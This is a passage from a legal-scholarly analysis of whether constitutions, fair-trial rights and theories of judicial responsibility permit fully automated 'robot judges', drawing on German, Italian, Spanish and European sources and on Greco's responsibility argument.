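| Spain, Organic Law 7/2021, Article 14 | Yes | Human intervention in the review of automated decisions in criminal matters | No; a statute can authorise it |
| Spain, Royal Decree-law 6/2023, Articles 56 and 57 | Yes | Acts that require legal interpretation, and validation of machine drafts | Yes, except for procedural steps and simple decisions without legal interpretation |
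| France, data-protection law, Article 47 | Yes | Assessments of conduct, free of automated personality evaluation | Largely, where personal data are involved; it has no general exception for courts |
| CEPEJ charter, 2018 | No | User control and access to a court | No, if a litigant can still reach a court |
| CEPEJ guidelines, 2025 | No | Effective oversight, with time and freedom to depart from the output | They treat generative AI as assistance, without legal force |

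## Whether constitutions and the right to a fair trial require a human judge

A parliament could repeal national statutes that prevent the use of a robot judge, and the GDPR would let it authorise automated rulings with suitable safeguards. Opponents therefore look for rules that an ordinary parliamentary majority cannot change, mainly in national constitutions and the right to a fair trial. None of these texts mentions machines, so the dispute is about what words such as "judge" and "tribunal" mean, and whether it matters that the drafters had only people in mind.

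### The German Basic Law

The German argument rests mostly on four articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. In *Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz* (2022), the presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte concluded that each of these articles rules out a robot judge.

Article 92 entrusts judicial power to "the judges". According to the presidents, this means that judicial power must remain a public task exercised by natural persons. A judge has to take the decision directly and answer for it. Following a Constitutional Court ruling of 1957, they define "decision" as finding and pronouncing what the law requires. In our passenger's case, the decision is the order at the end of the judgment. A program that only records flight numbers raises no problem under Article 92.

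The presidents see a grey area where software prepares the decision. They think coded rules are probably harmless, because a person set every step in advance. They are much warier of systems that learn from data, because a judge who cannot follow how the system reached a result cannot take responsibility for it.

Article 97 makes judges independent and subject only to the law. To apply the law, the presidents argue, a judge must be able to read information in the context of the case, make value judgments, notice exceptions, and consider with empathy how a ruling will affect people. They wrote in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, that a machine cannot do this, and concluded that Article 97 excludes a "judge automaton". This part of their argument rests on a claim about technology and would no longer hold if a machine could do these things.

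Article 101 guarantees the right to the lawful judge, meaning a judge fixed in advance by law. The presidents hold that the state breaches this right if it lets anyone who does not meet the requirements of Article 92 decide a case, and that letting an AI system pronounce judgment would be such a breach. Article 103 gives everyone the right to be heard in court, which entitles the parties to speak, learn what is in the file, and have the court take account of what they say. The presidents read "in court" as "before a judge within the meaning of Article 92", which also excludes full automation.

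Articles 101 and 103 therefore add less than they seem to. Their requirement of a human judge depends on Article 92, so if "judge" in that article could include a machine, the argument from the other two would largely fail.

Germany's code of civil procedure already expressly allows courts to process payment orders by machine, and a debtor who never objects ends up with an enforcement order that has the effect of a default judgment. One can defend this on the ground that no one is judging, since no one examines the claim. The presidents also note that Articles 92 and 103 do not apply to the *Rechtspfleger*, the senior court officers responsible for much of this work. But they insist that a machine cannot replace a Rechtspfleger either, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which a computer handles the standard cases.

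### Enders, Greco and the word "judge"

The German jurist Enders argued in a 2018 article that the lawful judge in Article 101 is clearly a natural person. Luís Greco, a Brazilian criminal law scholar influential in Germany, replied in a 2020 book that Enders assumes what he has to prove. Greco argues that Enders gives no reason for reading "judge" so narrowly, and that the drafters could not have meant to exclude robot judges because they could not conceive of them. Florio (2024) recounts the exchange in *Predictive Justice in Criminal Matters*.

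Greco is right about that sentence, but there are better reasons for Enders's conclusion. Article 92 entrusts judicial power to the judges and says that the courts exercise it. If the drafters had cared only about the institution, they could have left the judges out. Article 97 protects permanent judges against dismissal and transfer, and Article 98 lets the Constitutional Court remove a federal judge who attacks the constitutional order. Both rules assume that a judge is a person who can be removed from office. The presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte also point to the German Judiciary Act, which requires judges to have social competence and to swear that they will judge to the best of their knowledge and conscience. The Act is weaker evidence, because parliament can amend it and an ordinary statute cannot settle what the constitution means.

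Greco could answer that this shows only that the drafters expected human judges, which nobody disputes. Constitutional provisions often cover things their drafters did not know about. For example, the Basic Law's protection of telecommunications was written when people used the telephone and telegraph, but it also covers e-mail because it needs protection for the same reasons.

So the purpose of each article matters. The lawful judge clause exists mainly to stop the government from choosing a judge to suit a case. If a single program handled every flight claim in Germany, the government would have no judge to choose, so the program might serve this purpose better than a court roster does. A machine is harder to reconcile with Article 92. The word "entrusted" suggests that the drafters were relying on something about persons, perhaps that they have a conscience or can be held to account. If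 so, Enders's conclusion is defensible but rests on the wrong article. Greco himself rejects the robot judge, but his reason is that a machine cannot bear responsibility for its decisions.

### The Italian Constitution

Italian jurists often say that a robot judge would conflict with "half a dozen constitutional principles", a phrase Florio quotes with some scepticism. Under the first paragraph of Article 25, the Italian version of the lawful judge principle, nobody may take a person away from the natural judge whom the law has designated in advance. Article 102 gives the judicial function to ordinary magistrates and forbids the creation of new special judges. Florio thinks Greco's reply to Enders also answers arguments based on both provisions, since the provisions too use the words "judge" or "magistrate" without explaining why a machine could not be one.

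This reasoning seems too hasty for Article 102. Under Article 106, magistrates normally get their posts through a competitive examination, so the constitution specifies a good deal about what a magistrate is. A program set up to decide only flight claims would also resemble the special judge that Article 102 prohibits, unless it worked inside an ordinary court.

Florio takes more seriously the objection based on the second paragraph of Article 101, which makes judges subject only to the law, whereas prediction software would follow precedent. But he notes that many Italian jurists now read "law" in this article broadly enough to include case law. That reading weakens the objection considerably, although a human judge can still abandon a line of precedent when she thinks it misreads the statute. The objection never applied very well to coded rules, which a programmer can take straight from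 the statute.

In criminal cases, the second paragraph of Article 25 also requires that punishment be based on a law that was in force before the act. Some writers fear that the algorithm would itself become the norm. Florio suggests that courts might one day reinterpret the provision to include algorithmic rules, or accept that a person convicted by a robot judge is punished "by virtue of a law" if a statute had introduced the robot judge. These are guesses about what a future court might tolerate. Today an accused could fairly object that he cannot learn in advance from a trained model's internal weights what is punishable.

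Article 111 requires that the parties to a trial be able to contest each other's case on equal terms, before an impartial third party and within a reasonable time. Courts must give reasons for all their decisions, and parties can challenge judgments before the Court of Cassation for errors of law. A machine has no personal stake in a flight claim, and a faster court would help meet the time requirement. The duty to give reasons is harder for a machine to meet, because the reasons must let the higher court check how the lower one reached its result.

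Florio concludes that the Italian provisions do not permanently bar a robot judge, but he opposes one on the philosophical ground that justice has to remain human.

### How Spanish jurists argue

Gómez Colomer, in *Problemas legales del juez robot desde una perspectiva procesal y orgánica*, a lecture of June 2022, lists the constitutional rights that a robot judge might infringe, as they come up in public debate:

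- equality, if the algorithm has absorbed prejudices
- the right of defence, because the accused does not know how the machine "reasons"
- the right of appeal, because a party who gets no reasons does not know why he lost
- the right to a process with full guarantees, because hearings and the judge's direct contact with the evidence would lose their point
- privacy, because such systems need huge amounts of data that governments or companies could misuse

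This approach is based on what the litigant would lose, while the German one is based on who the judge is. It is easier to explain to our passenger, but its conclusion is less absolute because engineers and legislators could try to meet each objection, for example by testing the system for bias, publishing its rules and holding a hearing before it decides. The objection that a machine gives no reasons applies to a statistical predictor, but a coded program can list every step it took. A language model can also produce pages of reasons, though the model's reasons may not show how it reached the result.

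Article 117 of the Spanish Constitution offers a more direct argument for requiring a human judge. It says that judges and magistrates administer justice and describes them as independent, irremovable, responsible and subject only to the rule of law. "Irremovable" and "responsible" fit a person who holds an office. Gómez Colomer also observes that a robot is neither a natural nor a legal person under the Spanish Civil Code, so it is unclear what kind of office-holder it could be.

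### Whether an amendment could admit a robot judge

Two-thirds of each legislative chamber in Germany could amend the constitution's articles on judges (Articles 92, 97, 101 and 103) to allow a robot judge. Article 79(3) bars any amendment affecting the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not list the four articles on judges. Opponents would therefore have to show that a robot judge violates human dignity or the rule of law itself.

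The presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte think the state would violate a person's dignity if it degraded her to a mere object of proceedings or reduced her to the numerical logic of a machine. This argument is persuasive for a defendant who faces prison, but less so for a passenger who is owed €250 under a fixed scale and may care more about getting the money quickly than about whether a human decides her claim.

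The Constitutional Court has also read Article 79(3) narrowly. In 1970 it upheld, over the dissent of three judges, an amendment that moved the review of some secret surveillance from the courts to a body appointed by parliament. The majority held that parliament may not abandon a principle in the unamendable core but may modify one for good reasons, and it required the substitute body to offer control equivalent to that of a court. If the courts could lose their role there, an amendment that let a machine decide simple money claims, with an appeal to a human, would probably survive, but one that let a machine imprison people with no human involved probably would not.

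Italy has a comparable limit. Its Constitutional Court held in 1988 that even a constitutional amendment cannot overturn the supreme principles of the legal order, and in 2014 it counted the judicial protection of fundamental rights among them. Whether this limit rules out a robot judge depends on whether judicial protection has to come from a human. Spain's constitution has no unamendable core. Changing Article 24, which contains the rights to a fair trial and to the lawful judge, would take a two-thirds majority in two successive parliaments and a referendum. Changing Article 117 would normally require three-fifths of each chamber. Spain could therefore amend its constitution to allow a robot judge, and only European law would stand in the way.

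### Who controls the program

Using a program to decide cases could also threaten a court's independence. A justice ministry that buys a program to decide flight compensation claims may choose what data to train it on, how strictly it should apply the term "extraordinary circumstances", and when to update it. The ministry could then help airlines win more often by changing a setting, without speaking to a judge.

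De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, worries about a less visible danger. He imagines a case-law database that discards rulings that depart from the Court of Cassation's dominant line or, in a worse future, from the government's. The judge would see only the remaining rulings and believe she had formed her own view. De Robbio asks who would notice, since neither judges nor lawyers can see how the database selects its results. Like Iannone, he objects to leaving such systems to the ministry alone, and he bases this on Article 101.

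The German presidents draw a similar line. In their view, the protected core of a judge's work includes taking evidence, conducting the hearing, deciding the case and writing the judgment, and neither software developers nor the administration may control the content of that work. A ministry may not order judges to use decision-support software. Nor may it force them to use it through staffing, for example by calculating how many judges a court needs on the assumption that they all use AI for flight claims, because they could then not get through their work without it. But the presidents accept that the administration or a private company may build a transparent tool under the judiciary's control.

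Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, adds a warning about the influence of AI suppliers. In her 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, she writes that few companies can provide these systems, that courts can become dependent on one of them, and that trade secrets may keep judges from assessing errors and bias. She also cites China, where AI tools monitor judges' decisions and give judges an incentive to conform to the model's output.

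The Polish jurist Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, doubts that any of this counts against machines in particular, since human judges are also "programmed" by their education, their prejudices and the databases they search. In Górski's view, independence means that nobody interferes with the decision, so a minister who alters an algorithm violates it as much as one who telephones a judge. Górski also sees an advantage for machines, because an expert can examine the data behind an algorithm but nobody can look inside a judge's mind.

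He is right that the wrong is the same, but its scale differs. A telephone call can influence one judge, who may refuse and report it. A changed setting can influence every flight claim in the country, and the program will not report the interference. His point about transparency applies well to coded rules that the court publishes but poorly to a commercial language model. The model's developer may keep the training data secret, and even experts who have the data cannot fully explain the model's behaviour.

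The independence argument is strong, but it does not show that the judge must be human. It applies to a biased search tool as well as to a robot judge. A judicial council could also address much of the concern by building, testing and locking its own program.

### Article 6 of the Convention and Article 47 of the Charter

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing, in public and without unreasonable delay, before a tribunal that is independent, impartial and set up by law. It covers disputes about civil rights and criminal charges. The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* describes the right to a fair trial as the main human right affected by AI in the justice system. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is worded almost identically and applies when member states implement EU law. Our passenger can rely on both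 articles because her claim rests on an EU regulation.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, has defined a tribunal by its function. *Belilos* (1988) describes it as a body that decides matters within its competence on the basis of rules of law, after proceedings conducted in a prescribed manner. A machine might fit this description. But in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), a case about irregular judicial appointments, the Court said that the very notion of a tribunal requires judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity, and it would be odd to speak of a program's moral integrity. The Court was concerned with politicians who appoint the wrong people, however, so using this passage against machines is open to the same objection that Greco made to Enders.

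Górski's answer depends on whether a trial decided by AI would be "fair". He goes through the elements of a fair trial and finds that AI would speed up proceedings and would not affect legal representation or public access. However, the Court requires a tribunal to examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence properly. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, it criticised the national courts for making no effort to analyse one of the applicant's allegations. Górski argues that AI cannot give complicated cases this kind of attention. One of his examples is free speech, where a judge must know how much exaggeration the public accepts in criticism. Górski makes an exception for undisputed invoices and similar claims.

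Writing in 2023, he limits his conclusion to AI "in its current state of development", and the systems have improved a great deal since. More importantly, his argument establishes a right to careful examination, which requires a human only as long as machines examine cases badly. His remaining point depends less on the technology. Courts also check the other branches of government, and must sometimes sense when a parliament or government has stopped functioning. That is a good reason to keep humans on constitutional courts, but it has little relevance to a case about a late flight to Munich.

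An argument from dignity depends less on what machines can do. *AI in the Courtroom*, a chapter by Lefley and Mimi Zou, treats human dignity as a principle for interpreting Article 6. On this view, dignity includes protection from dehumanisation, and reading Article 6 this way gives it a "thicker" meaning. A litigant before a machine risks not being heard, or not receiving human judgment or empathy. The chapter concludes that this reading "strongly suggests" the need to keep human judges at the core of the judicial process.

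Article 6 does not mention dignity, but the Strasbourg court has repeatedly called respect for human dignity part of the very essence of the Convention, so an argument based on dignity is legitimate. It can be criticized as circular, though, because if the harm is not being judged by a human, the argument assumes that people are entitled to human judgment. The claim about not being heard is more promising, because the right to be heard already exists. Yet many small claims are decided entirely on paper, and our passenger may never see the judge who signs her judgment, though she at least knows that somebody was responsible for reading her complaint.

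Satterthwaite goes further than Lefley. In her report of 16 July 2025, she states that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. She relies mainly on Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that guarantees a fair trial. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some said that family cases require sensitivity. Others said that only a human finding of guilt respects a defendant's dignity, or that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasons. Satterthwaite also rejects an exception for small claims, because a small sum can matter greatly to poor litigants, who she writes "should not be required to forfeit the right to human adjudication".

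This is the clearest statement of the right by an international official, but it does not bind courts or governments. A special rapporteur is an independent expert, and Satterthwaite presents the right as her own view, without deriving it step by step from the treaty. "Access" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a human judge from the beginning or on appeal.

Under the Convention, a right of appeal is sometimes enough to satisfy Article 6. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), which concerned disciplinary proceedings against doctors, the Court accepted that a body may decide first without meeting the article's requirements if a court with full power to re-examine the case can review its decision. By analogy, a machine could rule on the passenger's claim as long as she could then have a human judge reconsider the facts and the law. A state would have a stronger case if it set up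 the machine as an administrative office rather than a court, because in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) the Court refused to extend this exception to an ordinary criminal court, which had to meet the standards of Article 6 itself.

All these judgments concern human decision-makers, so commentators have to apply them to AI by analogy. Lefley's chapter treats whether there is a right to a human judge as an open question and describes several difficulties in applying Article 6 to machines. Satterthwaite quotes the Supreme Court of Pakistan on the need for a human listener. The court wrote in March 2025 that legitimacy comes from "the belief that a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

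The EU's Court of Justice considered police screening of air passengers' data in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It warned that the opacity of self-learning systems could deprive people of their right to an effective remedy under Article 47, because they might never learn why the system had picked them out. The ruling supports a right to an explanation that a court can check, but it does not settle whether that court must have a human judge.

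In May 2025, the Master of the Rolls, England's second most senior judge, asked what rights people should have to protect fair decision-making "in addition to article 6". He would have little reason to ask this if Article 6 plainly guaranteed a human at every stage. *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* also suggests that injured people might prefer an AI to set their damages quickly, especially if they could still appeal to a human judge.

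### The reservation of humanity

The doctrine of the reservation of humanity comes from administrative law, and in Italy a dispute about schoolteachers did much to shape it. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. It sent some far from home, despite their stated preferences and without an explanation they could understand. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in such cases that the administration could use algorithms, provided that people could know how they worked and that a human could check, confirm or reject the result.

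In the same year the Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé argued for a *reserva de humanidad*, which would reserve discretionary powers for humans. An official who uses such powers has to weigh the interests of the people affected, and Ponce thinks a machine without empathy cannot do this properly. Automation is less of a problem where the law dictates the outcome. German administrative law similarly allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

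If a human must remain in charge of a teacher's posting, it seems to follow that a human must also remain in charge of a court judgment, which is harder to undo. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 makes this a legal requirement, but it is much broader than Ponce's version of the doctrine. Ponce's version protects discretion, while Article 15 reserves every decision on law, facts and evidence, however mechanical. Applied to courts, Ponce's version would require a human judge for the diesel buyer's case, because the court has to choose the damages from a range. It would not clearly require one for our passenger's case if the airline admits the delay and offers no excuse.

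Supporters of the broad version therefore need a reason specific to courts. The best one is probably that people go to court to challenge the state, including its automated decisions. A teacher who contests the ministry's algorithm would gain little from a hearing before another program the government had bought. This reason is strong in administrative and criminal cases but much weaker in private disputes, such as a passenger's claim against an airline.

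## Whether power to judge requires a person who can be responsible

Greco (2020) rejects Enders's argument from the word "judge" and thinks a robot judge could decide well. In *Poder de julgar sem responsabilidade de julgador*, he argues for forbidding robot judges anyway because nobody would be responsible for their decisions, a problem that no constitutional amendment could remove. In a later English version, *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, he reluctantly accepts that robot judges are possible but firmly rejects the idea that the law may permit them.

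### The argument step by step

Greco's reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. A robot judge is feasible and might decide well. Critics object that computers cannot make value judgments, that they make mistakes and discriminate, and that they give no reasons or only insincere ones. Greco thinks that engineers can solve these problems or that human judges have them to a greater degree.
2. Law ties power over other people to responsibility for how one uses it.
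3. Someone can credibly take responsibility for a decision about another person's life only if she is vulnerable in the same way as that person.
4. A machine has no life that can go wrong, so it cannot be responsible for what it decides.
5. A machine therefore may not judge, however good its decisions are.

Greco believes that the link between power and responsibility reaches far beyond law. Florio quotes him on the old theological problem of why an all-powerful God does not bear unlimited responsibility. In the Christian answer, God becomes a human being. Greco takes this to show that someone powerful can credibly accept responsibility only through shared experience.

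In Greco's view, the machine shares none of that experience. It does not know what it is like to feel pain, to spend years in prison that nobody can give back, or to lose a case after being sure of being right. It can simulate respect for the defendant but cannot feel any. People often call AI a black box because they cannot see how it reaches a result. Greco adds that the box is empty, meaning that the machine has no inner experience.

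The Argentine jurist Daniel Pastor, whom Florio contrasts with Greco, would say that this merely describes the justice we are used to. He attributes resistance to robot judges to laziness and fear of the unknown. He compares today's lawyers to early humans who are given modern farm machinery and use it only for purposes they already know. Greco is open to this objection when he appeals to what "we understand by law", since people could come to understand it differently. But his claim about power and responsibility is a moral one, and its age is not evidence against it.

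His concession that the machine may decide well raises a harder problem. If it decided better than human judges, some people would go to prison under his ban because a human got the case wrong. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, an American article, uses baseball to examine whether a reasonable objection to robot judges can rest on anything other than accuracy. A robot umpire has called balls and strikes in the top minor league. Few fans would want worse calls just so that a person is responsible for them, but a wrong call in baseball doesn't take away anyone's liberty.

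Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises another objection that, like Greco's, would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could predict how a good human judge would rule, because its prediction would come from correlations between features of legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. This objection is that the machine would lack reasons for its rulings, while Greco's would apply even if it had excellent ones.

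### Why he relies on vulnerability and not on free will

Greco argues that a person and her judge must share the experience of being vulnerable. He says expressly that his argument does not depend on free will. Lawyers usually connect responsibility with freedom, because we blame people for what they could have avoided, so the obvious argument against a robot judge would be that a program only carries out calculations and has no choice. Greco has good reason to avoid that argument, because philosophers and criminal lawyers still dispute whether humans have free will. If they do not, a human judge would fail the same test.

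Greco thinks his argument would still hold if machines gave the impression of thinking, or had bodies with five senses, because anything that can have a backup copy has no reason to fear for its existence. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing listed things that people said a computer would never do, such as learning from experience or using words properly. Computers now do some of them quite well, but Greco points out that the list does not include knowing that one is mortal.

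The point about backups is weaker than it looks, because engineers could build a machine that nobody can copy, and it would be strange if that qualified it to be a judge. Greco would presumably reply that such a machine still has no life to lose, but then the lack of a life is what disqualifies it, and the backup only illustrates that lack.

Much of this comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later became a fierce critic of AI. A 1990 book by Weizenbaum and Klaus Haefner warns against the "grand error" of defining humanity by what humans can do and computers cannot. Greco hopes in a footnote that he has avoided this error, and he mostly has, because his argument concerns what can happen to people more than what they can do.

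### Who else could be responsible

An accountability gap exists when a wrong decision harms someone and no person or body has to answer for it. The state could close much of this gap by paying for its program's mistakes. That would not satisfy Greco, because paying for the damage is different from being responsible for the decision. He therefore asks whether anyone could be responsible in the machine's place.

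He first considers whether the programmer could be the responsible judge. Teams write complex software, their members come and go, and probably nobody understands the whole program. If it learns from data, even its creators cannot predict what it will do. Even if one "judge-programmer" did understand everything, she would in effect decide every case in the country, which is far too much power for a lawful judge. Cox (2026) cites the American scholar Frank Pasquale, who wants robots to be traceable to their creators and identified with them. Tracing the program would help an injured party find someone to sue, but it would not make the programmers the judges of the case.

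Greco also rejects the company that owns the program, drawing on warnings about the power of the dominant technology firms. His premises also support a simpler objection, that a company can pay damages but cannot know what it is like to lose a case or go to prison.

Greco finds it harder to dismiss the case of a litigant who consents to a robot judge. He imagines a member of an oppressed minority for whom the robot judge is the only chance of an impartial decision, and he asks whether anyone may deny her that hope. He answers that fear of discrimination has extorted her consent. Necessity could still justify the machine, he argues, but a state should not build an institution on an emergency solution. He calls the robot judge a "plan B" and a reason for sadness, and he worries that a state that adopts it will give up on the original plan of fair human judges.

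This argument is persuasive as a warning to governments, but it offers little to someone whose case is about to be heard. It also applies better to criminal trials than to private disputes. Parties to a commercial contract can already choose an arbitrator instead of a court, so their consent matters a good deal. An accused person has no such choice and is much more likely to consent out of fear.

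The remaining individual candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Some criminal lawyers think that machines could be culpable, at least if they became self-aware. Greco replies that only someone with an impoverished picture of human beings could seriously hold this view. He traces that picture to AI pioneers such as Marvin Minsky, who called the human being a machine made of meat, and to Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload themselves as software. He also sees a genocidal attitude behind the idea of machine responsibility.

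This is the weakest part of his case. A lawyer can treat responsibility as something society assigns for practical purposes without wanting to replace humanity with software. Many legal systems already fine companies, which feel no pain. The better reply is that a fine on a company reaches people, since shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, while the state would be paying itself if a court fined its own program.

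Greco considers the objection that institutions could bear the responsibility instead. Modern liberalism distrusts the virtue of individuals and relies on good institutions to restrain them, so his insistence on a responsible person might seem closer to Plato's wise statesman or Max Weber's charismatic leader. He answers that a state has no original right to rule and derives its legitimacy from responsible individuals, so the search for who is responsible cannot end with the state. A robot judge would separate the exercise of power from individual responsibility in a way that no earlier institution has done.

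### The assistant as a Trojan horse

Greco thinks the argument also applies to decision support, even though a human judge who signs a machine's draft can be responsible for it. He expects judges to feel an almost irresistible temptation to accept machines' work uncritically, because machines process so much information and have such an aura of infallibility. The temptation will increase as the machines get better, presumably because judges who check the drafts will find fewer mistakes. At some point the judge will only be signing what the machine has decided, so Greco calls the assistant a Trojan horse for the robot judge. He writes that a justice system that decides 280 cases with one click is acting as an administration.

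The rest of his argument concerns the philosophical question of whether a machine can be responsible, but his claim that judges will stop reading is a prediction, which experience can confirm or refute. The risk also depends on the kind of help the software gives. Copying the airline's address into a file involves no view of the law that a judge might be tempted to accept. Stuttgart's pre-filled rejections of diesel appeals are more tempting to approve unread than a Frauke draft, whose outcome the judge has apparently already chosen.

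One could object that judges at high courts have long signed drafts written by human assistants. Greco could reasonably reply that a human assistant is also a responsible person, can tell the judge about any doubts she has about the draft, and does not seem infallible.

Florio accepts almost all of Greco's reasoning and hopes courts will avoid algorithmic help with decisions, even in trivial cases. He adds two reasons. First, judges who rely on machines may lose the ability to judge, much as drivers who always use GPS lose their sense of direction, a comparison he takes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The second comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks judging takes imagination, sympathy and emotion as well as calculation.

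Florio writes about criminal justice, where caution is easiest to defend, but even there he needs more evidence than a comparison with GPS to make his case against AI assistance. His appeal to sympathy also makes his argument somewhat weaker than Greco's, because critics can answer that many human judges show little sympathy. Greco requires only that the judge be someone who could be in the defendant's place, whether or not the judge is kind.

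### Juries, secret votes and judges who rarely pay

Courts already contain people who exercise great power and hardly have to answer for it. In an English criminal trial, the jury convicts or acquits without giving reasons, and jurors generally commit an offence if they reveal what they said in the jury room. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted verdicts without reasons, provided that other safeguards let the accused understand why the jury convicted him. German judges on a panel vote in secret, so the loser normally cannot find out who voted against him. Judges also rarely face liability for a wrong judgment. Greco's argument that power to judge requires responsibility therefore seems to prove too much, because it would also cast doubt on these juries and judges.

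The objection succeeds against anyone who takes responsibility to mean giving reasons or paying damages, but Greco means something else by it. Jurors are ordinary mortals who could one day stand trial themselves, and the traditional idea of a jury of one's peers is close to his own. A judge on a secret panel knows how she voted and has to live with it. Cox gives a new reason to doubt that human decision-makers are preferable because they can explain themselves, and another to doubt that machines are preferable because they decide better. The first doubt affects Greco less than most opponents of robot judges, since his case does not depend on explanations.

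But if Greco is right that a decision-maker can be responsible without explaining her decision, without facing consequences for mistakes and without anyone knowing how she voted, her responsibility might make no difference that the losing party could notice. Greco can say that it still matters morally whether a person or a thing sent somebody to prison, and many people would agree. His argument offers little else to persuade those who don't.

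### Being answerable and being able to suffer

A dog can suffer, but when it bites a child we hold the owner responsible. So the capacity to suffer is not enough for responsibility, and it may not be necessary either. We usually want officials to answer for their decisions, which means justifying them, correcting them when they are wrong and accepting the consequences. A judge who felt nothing when she sent people to prison would be alarming, but she could still do all of this.

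Souza e Silva Júnior (2025), in *A impossibilidade jurídica do juiz robô*, agrees with Greco's conclusion but bases it on answerability. The Brazilian jurist follows the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who holds that judges have a political responsibility to give only rulings that fit a wider theory of principles, even when a ruling seems right on its own. That theory must also support other rulings they consider correct. Souza e Silva Júnior thinks nobody can demand this of an algorithm.

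The unfeeling judge poses no problem for this version, but technical progress could weaken it more easily. If a program produced a coherent justification and kept to the same principles in later cases, it would be harder to explain what was missing.

A preprint, *What is it like to be a Judge*, argues that responsibility depends on a lasting self. A human judge keeps the same conscience through decades of experience, while developers may retrain or replace a model before the appeal court hears the case. Nobody then remains who could have an obligation to the parties. This is a problem for a court that rents a commercial language model, though the court could require the supplier to preserve the old version. Human judges also retire or die before an appeal, and their judgments do not lapse for that reason.

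The best defence of Greco is that being responsible for a decision takes more than justifying it or apologising for it. A language model can write a justification and an apology, but it has nothing to lose. Blame or dismissal matters to a human judge because she has a reputation, a career and a limited number of years. This seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Greco's. It shows only that a judge must have something at stake, which a person could have without ever imagining what prison is like. It also leaves open whether that person must decide every case herself.

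### Whether a legislature could take responsibility

Greco says that the state's legitimacy comes from responsible individuals, and members of parliament are such individuals. Suppose a parliament passes a statute adopting a program for flight claims, publishes the program's rules and has an independent body supervise it. Wolff (2022), in *Algorithmen als Richter*, a German doctoral thesis on the constitutional limits of machine decisions, considers an independent state board for algorithms and a system of state certification. If the program turned out badly, voters could remove the majority that had adopted it.

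States already let mindless procedures settle serious matters. In much of Germany, for example, drawing lots can decide a tied mayoral election. People accept this even though the lot isn't responsible for the result, because the legislature is responsible for choosing the method.

A defender of Greco can answer that a judgment, unlike a drawing of lots, declares the loser wrong by holding that the law requires this particular person to pay or go to prison. Parliament can take responsibility for a general rule but cannot foresee each case, which is one of the main reasons for having judges. If its members examined the cases one by one, they would be judging, which the separation of powers forbids. A supervisory board has a similar problem. It can test a program on thousands of cases without taking responsibility for any one of them, and if the board reviews each ruling before it takes effect,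 the program is no longer the judge.

The strength of this answer depends on what the program leaves undecided. If coded rules award the passenger €250 when the airline disputes nothing, Parliament has in effect decided her case in advance and can defend the result. But if a language model decides whether a storm was extreme, the members who voted for it could not say what they had approved. So a legislature can probably be responsible enough for a machine that carries out a decision the legislature has already made, but not for one that has to work out what the law means in a new situation.

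### Parking fines and prison sentences

Greco's strongest examples concern prison, but his premise covers every exercise of power over other people. Read strictly, it would require a human judge for a parking fine just as much as for a life sentence, which is hard to believe.

Greco does not seem to go that far. In a footnote to the English version, *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, he discusses Gless and Wohlers, two German-speaking criminal lawyers who see no problem in giving "routine decisions" to machines but do not count pre-trial detention as routine. Greco finds the category vague and offers his own argument as a way to make it more precise. He says his argument takes account of most of the examples given by another author, Engel, who would use computers for payment orders and for information from the commercial register, but not for penalty orders, which impose a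 criminal punishment without a trial. However, Greco is alarmed by Engel's suggestion that a computer might check whether a lawsuit is admissible, because the machine would then stand between the citizen and her judge.

This suggests that Greco cares less about the amount of money than about whether anyone is judging. A payment order against a debtor who doesn't respond settles no dispute. In Germany, an administrative authority usually issues parking fines, and a driver who objects can go to a judge. Greco's argument need not rule out automating either. But if the airline disputes our passenger's €250 claim, somebody has to judge it, and on Greco's premises that must be a person. Wolff lists mass proceedings, low-value claims and uncontested cases as types that might suit automation, but Greco's reasoning supports an exception only for uncontested cases.

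Souza e Silva Júnior opposes letting machines decide even small or simple disputes, arguing that this would create second-class citizens whose cases are treated as not deserving a human judge. The Brazilian constitution provides special courts with a faster and simpler procedure for such disputes, but people still decide them. Souza e Silva Júnior relies on Dworkin's principle that a state must treat everyone under its power with equal concern and respect, and doubts that even a constitutional amendment could allow machine decisions.

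Equal respect is a serious argument, and Satterthwaite's point that a small sum can matter greatly to a poor person supports it. It would rule out a system in which the rich could pay for a human judge while everyone else got a program. It is less convincing when the same program decides all claims of one type, for airlines and passengers alike, and the loser can have a human judge examine the case afresh. It is also unclear whether making a passenger wait a year and a half for a human judge to decide a €250 claim shows her respect.

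Greco could accept a limited exception like this without giving up his main idea. If a judge must be vulnerable to understand what she is taking from someone, the requirement should be strictest where a decision can take the most.

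## Whether a machine can find facts, interpret law and give reasons

Greco concedes that a robot judge might decide well, but many other opponents think that a machine cannot do a judge's work, or can only produce texts that look like the result of that work. Researchers can test part of this objection by giving a language model a case that real judges have already decided. The rest is a philosophical question that no experiment would settle.

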